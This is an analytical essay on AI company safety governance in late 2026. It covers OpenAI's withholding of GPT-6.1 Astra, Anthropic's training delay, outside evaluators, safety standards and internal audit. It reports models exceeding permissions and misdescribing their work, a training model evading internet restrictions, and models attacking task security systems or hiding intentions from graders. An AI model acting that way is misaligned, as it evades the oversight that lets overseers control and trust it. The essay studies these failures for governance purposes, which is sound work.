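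Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. This and the public defence of the result by the head of safety systems suggest that the process worked at the lower levels. Neither news report mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, or names the person who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, that would be the chief executive or someone he designated.

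Jain called the company's bar "extremely high", but neither report gives a figure for it. Outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI will hold the next version to the same standard.

Safety and sales also conflicted less in this case than it might seem. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misdescribes its work, so a product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back too. A better test would have been a model that customers loved and only the safety staff thought dangerous. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, because it had paused training the week before and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

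### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI a few days later. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, he had led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that a company rushing from one launch to the next could not take the care its technology needed.

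Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any particular rule. The company practises "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, finding problems in use and fixing them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he objects that trial and error makes some failures certain. Nuclear power and aviation build in enough redundancy that a single fault or mistake should not cause a disaster. Robinson thinks AI companies have far less of it, although losing control of an advanced system could do more harm than a meltdown.

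He gave an example from September, when a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system should have shut the model off automatically, but it only alerted staff (Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026)).

According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. Robinson also wants researchers to find a way, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

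OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring. This does not fully answer Robinson, since a company that pauses after each incident is still learning by trial and error. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had it, which weakens his argument.

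His example is about engineering as much as culture. An automatic shutdown that works protects people even when staff are overconfident, though a more careful company might have tested it sooner. Some online critics said that people who resign over matters of conscience should disclose how much company stock they have sold. It is fair to ask about their motives, but the answer doesn't affect whether the shutdown failed.

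Tom's Hardware also reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible given how fast the company was moving. If the person who led the drafting of the framework could not get OpenAI to consider a basic criticism of how it works, more junior staff probably could not either.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the largest planned delay himself. He wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the six-week training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular risk. Anthropic paused the releases because it thought its safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse,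 according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

During the delay, Anthropic plans to move more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects and set up computing systems that make its models harder to steal. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

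The 14-day wait works like a technical requirement because it applies even when nobody has noticed a problem. Its usefulness depends on what staff can find out in that time. If an important test takes 20 days, researchers could be using the model for six days before they see the result. Anthropic also set the rule itself, so it can shorten the wait.

Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Amodei described its delays as costly. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that an accident would cost more than a six-week delay. If so, the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when caution lowers its share price.

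Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes Amodei's essay as a sequel to his September call for the industry to slow down. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). News reports present the November decisions as his and mention no role for the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

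### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. This would go well beyond the company's earlier practice, which *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes as outside testing of models to check particular claims about their capabilities and safeguards.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November 2026. The terms, which the blogger thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are much narrower than Altman promised.

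- **Apollo** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- **METR** can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it had proposed a broader survey.
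- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who is not on the list might therefore keep quiet about a test that managers skipped, because OpenAI would learn that she had contacted Apollo.

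If an approved engineer told Apollo the same thing, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, such as a gap in the test records. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Access to Slack could matter a great deal, because the useful evidence before the Hugging Face attack included a team's puzzlement in May and some responders' advice in June, which might not appear in test results.

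Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also think the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to 爱范儿, former OpenAI executive Joshua Achiam responded that the public needed to know what kind of information they had mishandled. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

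OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and seek official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

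Reviewers with narrow access can still find problems. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee did the testing and found several new weaknesses.

### The same evaluator at Anthropic

METR has broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and the comparison is useful because only the companies' terms differ. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which are the most detailed that OpenAI's assessors have published.

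| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four claims about subversion | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management |
| Staff | Employees whom OpenAI approves | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Documents | Material on agreed models and periods | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see |
| Publication | Independent conclusions, with limits on the evidence it may cite | No company veto, and narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute |

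METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic gives some other evaluators less access than METR. It has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

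In May 2026, METR concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access five months later, so it chose an evaluator that it could not expect to be lenient.

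Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The comparison makes METR sound more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing, but it cannot delay a training run, and its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

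### Decisions that did not depend on the chief executive

Kolter's two requests are the clearest known cases of someone outside the chief executive's chain of command delaying a model at either company. The other pauses came from management. No independent body is publicly known to have stopped a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

This does not mean the committee is weak, since it has nobody to overrule when managers stop voluntarily. The pauses are also evidence against treating an AI company's chief executive as a purely commercial manager. Both chief executives called for the industry to slow down, and both companies held back models they could have sold.

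But AI companies had unusually little to lose from caution in late 2026. The Hugging Face attack had made another accident look more likely and more damaging, rivals were also slowing down, and Anthropic's investors did not punish its delay. In terms of the manager's threshold, D/(sL), the loss from delay (D) had fallen, while the loss from an accident (L) and the chief executive's share of it (s) had risen. A chief executive would therefore stop at a lower level of risk than before, even if nobody had gained new power to make him stop. If the public loses interest or a rival pulls ahead, the same calculation could favour proceeding.

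An independent body would then matter more, but OpenAI's leaders may not expect the foundation to do this job. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, also testified in Musk v. Altman. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description leaves out the foundation's most important power, though the question was about research and not the committee.

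OpenAI has agreed to publish an annual report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first one to cover when the committee delayed a model and when it learned of each incident. If the report also included what management had wanted in each case, outsiders could start to judge whether the committee has ever changed a decision.

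## Technical authority where engineering standards do not yet exist

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety bar, which is the kind of decision a technical authority makes. No professional body had set that bar, whereas a NASA engineer who rules on a waiver starts from a written requirement, such as a safety factor of 1.4.

### What a written standard does

A standard fixes the requirement before anyone knows which product will fail it. This matters because people who want a particular answer can often find a test that gives it. Suppose there are five reasonable tests for a dangerous capability, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the company must name its test in advance, the model's chance of getting through is also 20%. If managers can see all five results before deciding which test is most relevant, the chance that at least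 one is favourable rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the results are independent.

A standard also puts the burden of proof on the programme when a part falls short. If a bracket must hold 140 kilonewtons and breaks at 130, the programme has to show that it won't fail in flight. Without that requirement, managers can ask the engineer to prove that the bracket is dangerous, as the Shuttle's managers did with the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing.

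Standards also make exceptions visible. Investigators could count NASA's 3,233 waivers because NASA had put its requirements in writing. An AI company that has never set a maximum rate of successful misuse can accept a high rate without recording an exception.

### Measures, margins, statistics and tests

AI developers have no agreed measure of danger. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each limit. OpenAI suggested locating the limits with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests.

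The Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

This is difficult partly because models split text differently. Suppose one model treats each word as a single piece and gives the right word a probability of 1/16, so its perplexity is 16. A second model splits each word into two pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4. It predicts the whole word equally well, but its perplexity is 4. Even if companies corrected for this, they would be measuring general ability, and two equally able models could differ greatly in how readily they break rules.

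Safety margins are also missing for AI models. Engineers can break several brackets to see how much their strength varies, which helps them judge whether a safety factor of 1.4 is enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure. It treats test results as a lower bound because a user with better tools may get more capability out of a model than the testers did, but nobody knows how much more to allow for.

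Failure statistics are limited and quickly go out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which a model could attack the security systems around its task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the risk is zero. A model that makes no attempts in 100 independent runs could still have a true attempt rate of about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 30,000 attempts.

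A good record may not carry over to the next model either. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. By the end of the month the company had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Tests of a model's abilities become less informative over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was concerned that the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The replacement will have the same problem once the answers get into training data.

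These gaps also affect proposals for regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objects that the main requirements in an OpenAI policy blueprint, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

Frontier safety frameworks partly substitute for missing engineering standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early frameworks specified when to test and set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards were inadequate. They serve the first purpose of a standard, which is to commit the company before it knows the results. OpenAI also chooses in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability.

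The wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves a lot open to interpretation. A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether five systems are many. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that gives reviewers no number to compare with a test result.

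The burden of proof also changes partway through the process. The Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model lacks the dangerous capability if its scores stay below the chosen levels, so a weak test makes release more likely. Once the group decides that a model is dangerous, weak evidence makes delay more likely, because the group must be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release. A company that doubts its own tests therefore gains most from an outside check at the first stage.

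Under its framework, OpenAI fully tracks only the dangers it can measure. The ability to undermine safeguards, for example, is in a separate research category with lighter duties. This is understandable because a threshold needs a measurement, but it leaves the least understood dangers with the weakest requirements. OpenAI also asks its advisory group to make recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, an instruction that an independent author might have left out.

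### A Critical model before a Critical standard

The *Preparedness Framework* describes safeguards for models at the High level in some detail. For the Critical level, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, listed stricter controls, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet them |
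| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and described its safeguards in the same post |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI therefore took 25 days from its first public warning to declare the safeguards sufficient, without first updating the framework as it had planned. It is less clear whether OpenAI also broke the rule about halting development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed isolated test environments, restricted network access and closer monitoring on the day of the warning. If such a list counts as specifying safeguards, OpenAI was free to continue. If the framework meant a proper standard like the one for High models, all development of Astra should have stopped, but some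 smaller-scale work went on.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised safeguards that the framework was supposed to supply in advance. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid research progress showed that it needed a broader approach than the framework offered. Both accounts are plausible. OpenAI could hardly have written down in April 2025 what it learned in July, but it had 16 months to write some safeguards in advance.

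OpenAI improvised substantial safeguards. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity monitored. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Without a standard, nobody can say whether 91.5% is enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals. But if OpenAI had set a minimum of 95% in July, somebody would have had to explain in September why 91.5% was acceptable.

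### The narrower framework of May 2026

By the time of the Astra decision, OpenAI also had its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements.

| | *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
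| Main risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| If safeguards are inadequate | No release, and no further development at the Critical level until OpenAI specifies safeguards | No release |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI may use them |
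| Changes | The advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides | Major changes go to the foundation's safety committee and the Irish directors for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days |

OpenAI says it keeps the older document to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect its changing practices. The document can therefore define those risks differently from the law.

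Not For Private Gain argues that the newer framework is watered down. This is fair on the duty to halt development but less convincing on outside experts, because OpenAI decides under both documents whether it needs them. The newer framework also covers smaller disasters and has a stricter process for changes. It is weak for a technical authority because anyone who wants to stop a training run has to rely on the older document, which OpenAI can rewrite more easily.

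### A safety case with a separate reviewer

A company without an engineering standard to apply can ask the people who want to proceed to write a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed extending them to decisions about developing and releasing frontier AI. The people writing the case state a claim, such as "this model cannot escape its test environment", and supply the evidence. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest step in the argument even if nobody has agreed on a pass mark.

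OpenAI's September 2026 paper on safety cases for training groups its proposals under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them:

- Developers should track whether a model realises it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions.
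- Companies should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- A monitoring system should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

These practices are sensible, and several address faults that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But a safety case would also have to show that together they make a particular run safe enough. The September proposals covered only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

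An author who wants the training run to continue will build the safety case from claims she can support and may leave out the one she can't. A reviewer from outside the training team therefore needs to ask what is missing and be free to reject the case.

### Stopping when in doubt, and writing down why

Another option is to treat a danger as real until someone rules it out. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI has sometimes labelled a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. In Astra's case, however, the label led to stricter controls and partial pauses rather than a complete stop.

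If the default is to stop until tests exclude a danger, everyone who wants to proceed has a reason to improve the tests. But no finite number of tests can exclude a danger completely, so a company that applied this default literally would never release anything. The company has to state in advance what evidence would lift the stop.

A fixed procedure with recorded reasons relies less on the tests. It sets out who decides, on what evidence and by when, but not what they must decide. Fixing the procedure prevents managers from changing it when they dislike the likely result, and the recorded reasons let a later reviewer see whether the company treated similar models alike.

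OpenAI combines the two approaches in its rule for the most serious monitoring alerts. Safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that an alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they have no theory of how dangerous the model is. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

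The 30-minute rule works because a pause costs little and staff can check an alert quickly. A decision about release may cost months of revenue, and the doubt may take much longer to resolve, so managers are more likely to look for a way around the default.

### The planned standards body

An outside body could write the requirements instead. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN's coverage, reports that by mid-September leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing one that would test advanced models before release.

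Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up an AI safety group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI was still calling for common standards at the end of November, so the group had probably not produced any by then.

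OpenAI argues for common standards mainly on competitive grounds. It says that it lost ground when it paused its most capable models in September, and that shared rules would let companies be careful without falling behind. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it also wants standards to define what counts as good evidence. A shared body could help define this by pooling test results and near-miss reports from all three companies.

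It would start with its founders' gaps in knowledge, though, and they might prefer requirements they already meet. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need measurement standards and rules that force companies to fix what the testers find. A requirement that one of the founders currently fails would be an early sign of independence.

### A model that might be dangerous

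Suppose a company wants to release a model that may be able to break into well-defended computer systems by itself. Testers try it on 20 such systems. It fully breaks into none of them, but on three it finds a new flaw and fails only at the last step. These results don't show that the model has the capability, but they don't rule it out either, because with no successes in 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

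In its safety case, the release team claims that the model cannot complete an attack and that the safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use it for one. The reviewer rejects the first claim because of the near misses and the small sample. The case now depends entirely on the safeguards, so she asks the team to test them on the assumption that the model is fully capable of an attack. If the safeguards hold, she can approve the release without knowing whether the model is that capable.

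**A default of stopping.** The company has said it will lift the stop once it can exclude a success rate above 5%. That takes 59 systems without a success, so the testers need 39 more, or about four weeks of testing at ten a week. But if the true rate is 2%, the model has a 45% chance of getting through those 39 without a success. The default would therefore often hold back a model that the company considers acceptable.

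Under a fixed procedure, two experts write separate opinions before seeing each other's. A named officer approves or refuses the release within ten days and records her reasons, including what would change her mind. If she approves it because the model failed at the final step, and the next model completes that step, her recorded reasons will count against releasing that model.

An outside standards body requires the strongest safeguards for any model with near misses on more than 10% of systems. This model had them on 15%, so the company must add the safeguards or withhold the model, as must any rival with the same result. The decision takes minutes, but the 10% threshold could be badly wrong.

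The reviewed safety case works best here because it replaces a question nobody can answer with one the company can test. It would work less well if the danger came from the model's own behaviour during training, when there may be fewer safeguards. Stopping by default is more useful then, because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time, whereas continuing by mistake could repeat the Hugging Face attack.

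### Is authority without standards only opinion?

One objection is that a safety officer without a standard can offer only her opinion. She may be too cautious or too lenient, and may reject one model and approve a similar one a month later. A chief executive who has to give up months of revenue can reasonably ask why her judgment should outweigh his.

The objection has some force, but it applies equally to the people who want to release the model. If there is no standard for how safe a model must be, "safe enough to release" is an opinion too. The company still has to choose whose opinion prevails when the technical authority and the manager disagree, and the manager usually has a bonus or a deadline to consider.

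The early submarine and reactor authorities also started without complete standards, and wrote many of them by deciding cases. The Navy began SUBSAFE two months after the Thresher sank, without waiting for decades of statistics. Naval Reactors records the reasoning behind every technical requirement, so later engineers can see what problem a rule was meant to solve and whether it still applies.

AI companies will find this harder. Nobody can yet calculate what a model will do, whereas the Navy's engineers could calculate the pressure on a hull at a given depth and test steel until it broke. A rule drawn from one model may also be obsolete before anyone applies it to another. Submarines stay in service for decades, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and rejected its planned successor on 28 September.

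The companies cause some of the difficulty themselves. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, while members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms and the chair is expected to rotate. A group with that much turnover will struggle to remember the reasons for its earlier decisions unless it keeps very good records. Companies also share few of their cases with each other, so Anthropic cannot learn much from a model that OpenAI rejects.

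GPT-6.1 Astra could still set a useful precedent. If OpenAI published the scores and the level it had wanted them to meet, the managers of its next model would have to meet that level or explain why they had lowered it.

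## Applying the designs to an AI company

An AI company has to decide when to start or resume a training run, when staff may use a new model, when to release it to customers, and how to respond if something goes wrong. Resuming a training run is much like restarting a reactor, and releasing a model is like selling a batch of medicine. Internal use has no close industrial equivalent, because few manufacturers use their latest product to design the next one.

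The table sets out one way to organise these decisions, using parts of the industrial designs.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who can stop it | What they must see | Who hears an appeal, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or resume a training run | Research lead | Head of model assessment, who must agree first | Safety case for the run, tests of containment and monitoring, and any unexplained events | Chief executive within two days, board safety committee within five |
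| Use a model internally | Research head | The model's assessor, by not signing | Tests of this version, its tools and permissions, and how staff will monitor it | Chief executive within two days, committee within five |
| Release a model | Product head | Head of model assessment, or the committee | All of the above, tests of safeguards against misuse, and recorded dissents | Chief executive within five days, committee within ten |
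| Respond to an incident | Whoever notices it | Anyone on duty can pause the activity | Live logs, and earlier alerts from every team | Head of model assessment within a day, chief executive within two, committee within five |

In the first three rows, the activity stays off until the assessors agree or an appeal succeeds. The research or product head can appeal because assessors may refuse too often. The time limits are short because models don't stay current for long. OpenAI rejected the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra 25 days after it began releasing Astra, so a month-long appeal could outlast the model.

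After an incident, anyone on duty can stop the activity, but restarting it requires agreement from someone outside the team. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident plan that covers rating severity, notifying internal teams, finding the cause and reporting to the authorities, but the description does not name anyone who must agree before work resumes. Someone with that authority might have questioned OpenAI's restart of its cyber evaluations in July 2026.

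Companies can hold back a training run. OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But managers also chose when to restart. Under the design in the first row, they would have to share that decision.

### Research, assessment and assurance

AI safety teams often combine three jobs. Some staff do research that makes models safer, such as training them to respect limits. Others assess whether a particular model is safe enough for its next step. The third job is assurance, which means checking that the company's whole process works as claimed.

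Safety research would lose the most from a separate reporting line. A researcher who wants to change how a model learns has to persuade the people designing the training run before the run starts. OpenAI made a similar argument in July 2026, when its head of safety systems left and it moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

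This argument is good for research but weaker for assessment. Assessors should also be involved early, but they can be without sharing managers with the people they assess. BP's embedded specialists worked beside the drilling crews but reported to different managers. At OpenAI, Glaese could now decide a dispute between an assessor and a research lead, and she is responsible for both. She previously led alignment research and may well side with the assessor, but her successor might not.

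*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too. They want to finish quickly, so they may play down worrying results without realising it. Assessors therefore need a reporting line to an executive who isn't responsible for a launch, and protection against retaliation that affects their pay.

Assurance needs to be separate from both research and assessment. An assessor who has approved a model based on a faulty test is poorly placed to tell the board whether the company's tests are sound. Assurance staff should report to the board and never approve models.

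*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the three-lines model to AI companies, with research leads as the first line. Schuett advises against giving the risk function's duties to technical safety teams, because they rarely see risk management as their job. That could leave the risk function short of people who understand the models. A company could lend the function safety researchers for a year or two, provided they don't assess models they helped build.

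### Internal audit at an AI company

Directors who work part-time depend on what executives tell them. In his 2023 article, Schuett argues that an internal audit team could tell the board how far to trust those reports. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows its safety framework. They could also hear from whistleblowers, such as an engineer who thinks a model is starting to seek power and whose research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up.

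According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. An employee could raise the same concern with an internal auditor without the information leaving the company, so OpenAI would have less reason to object.

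*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a more detailed design with three levels.

| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Skills they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities and filters against misuse are reliable | Quickly, as attackers find new methods | Scarce AI safety expertise |
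| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Mostly ordinary IT and security auditing |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, who can override them, and how concerns reach the board | Slowest | Mostly interviewing and reviewing documents |

Their sample plan allows 100 days of work for auditing tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 for auditing misuse filters and 80 for auditing incident response. At 220 working days a year, this is less than two full-time auditors' work. A full plan would cover more, but it would still cost little for a company that trains frontier models.

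Auditors would see organisation charts and policies, written procedures, records of how people work, and technical material such as logs or models. Without interviews and incident records, they could judge whether a control was well designed but not whether staff used it. OpenAI's outside assessors have an odd mix of access by this standard. They can receive source code, ITPro reports, but not the company's internal Slack messages, according to an NPR story published by WXPR. An internal auditor could read both with less risk of a leak.

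**Staffing.** Gomez and colleagues think an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists gives a company the most flexibility. Employees can handle the most sensitive material, while the outsiders add expertise and credibility. Outsourcing the whole function would be faster, but a provider that also sells the company other services has a conflict of interest.

Anthropic has a similar problem with its first embedded evaluator, Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do rigorous work, but it could lose other revenue if it upsets Anthropic.

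Audits are annual by default, and quarterly for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. Auditors could also do an unplanned review in six to eight weeks, and automated checks could run continuously. But even a six-week review would have been too slow for deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gomez and colleagues accept that auditing fast-changing models before release may not be feasible. Auditors should therefore check the process and leave the decision on each version to assessors.

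There is little evidence that these arrangements would make an AI company safer. In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three-lines model reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone was better, but it included a small survey of how managers perceived risk, and Davis-Besse's staff surveys showed that perceptions can be wrong.

### A dispute over internal use

Suppose a company wants its researchers to use a new model that can write code and launch experiments. The research head values access to the model at $2 million a day. In tests, the model tried to get around its permissions in 3 of 200 tasks. A monitoring system is meant to block such attempts, but nobody has measured how many of this model's attempts it catches.

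The assessor wants a three-day test of the monitor first. The research head thinks the test is unnecessary and won't spare the engineers. Under the design in the first table, the dispute would go as follows.

- **Day 0.** The assessor refuses to sign, and writes down her reasons and what result would change her mind. The model stays in its test environment.
- **Day 1.** She and the research head write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, as in NASA's formal dissent. The head of model assessment supports her.
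- **Day 2.** The chief executive hears both sides and agrees with the research head. At BP, the dispute would end here. In this design, the head of model assessment takes it to the board's safety committee, and the model stays off.
- **Day 5.** Two committee members who are on call that week hear the case.

The committee estimates that researchers would give the model 5,000 tasks a day, so the model would try to get around its permissions about 75 times a day. The committee guesses that one in 1,000 of the attempts the monitor misses would cause an accident costing the company $3 billion.

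| Attempts the monitor catches | Attempts it misses per day | Average loss per day | Worth using at $2 million a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 | $22.5 million | No |
| 99% | 0.75 | $2.25 million | No, but it is close |
| 99.9% | 0.075 | $0.2 million | Yes |

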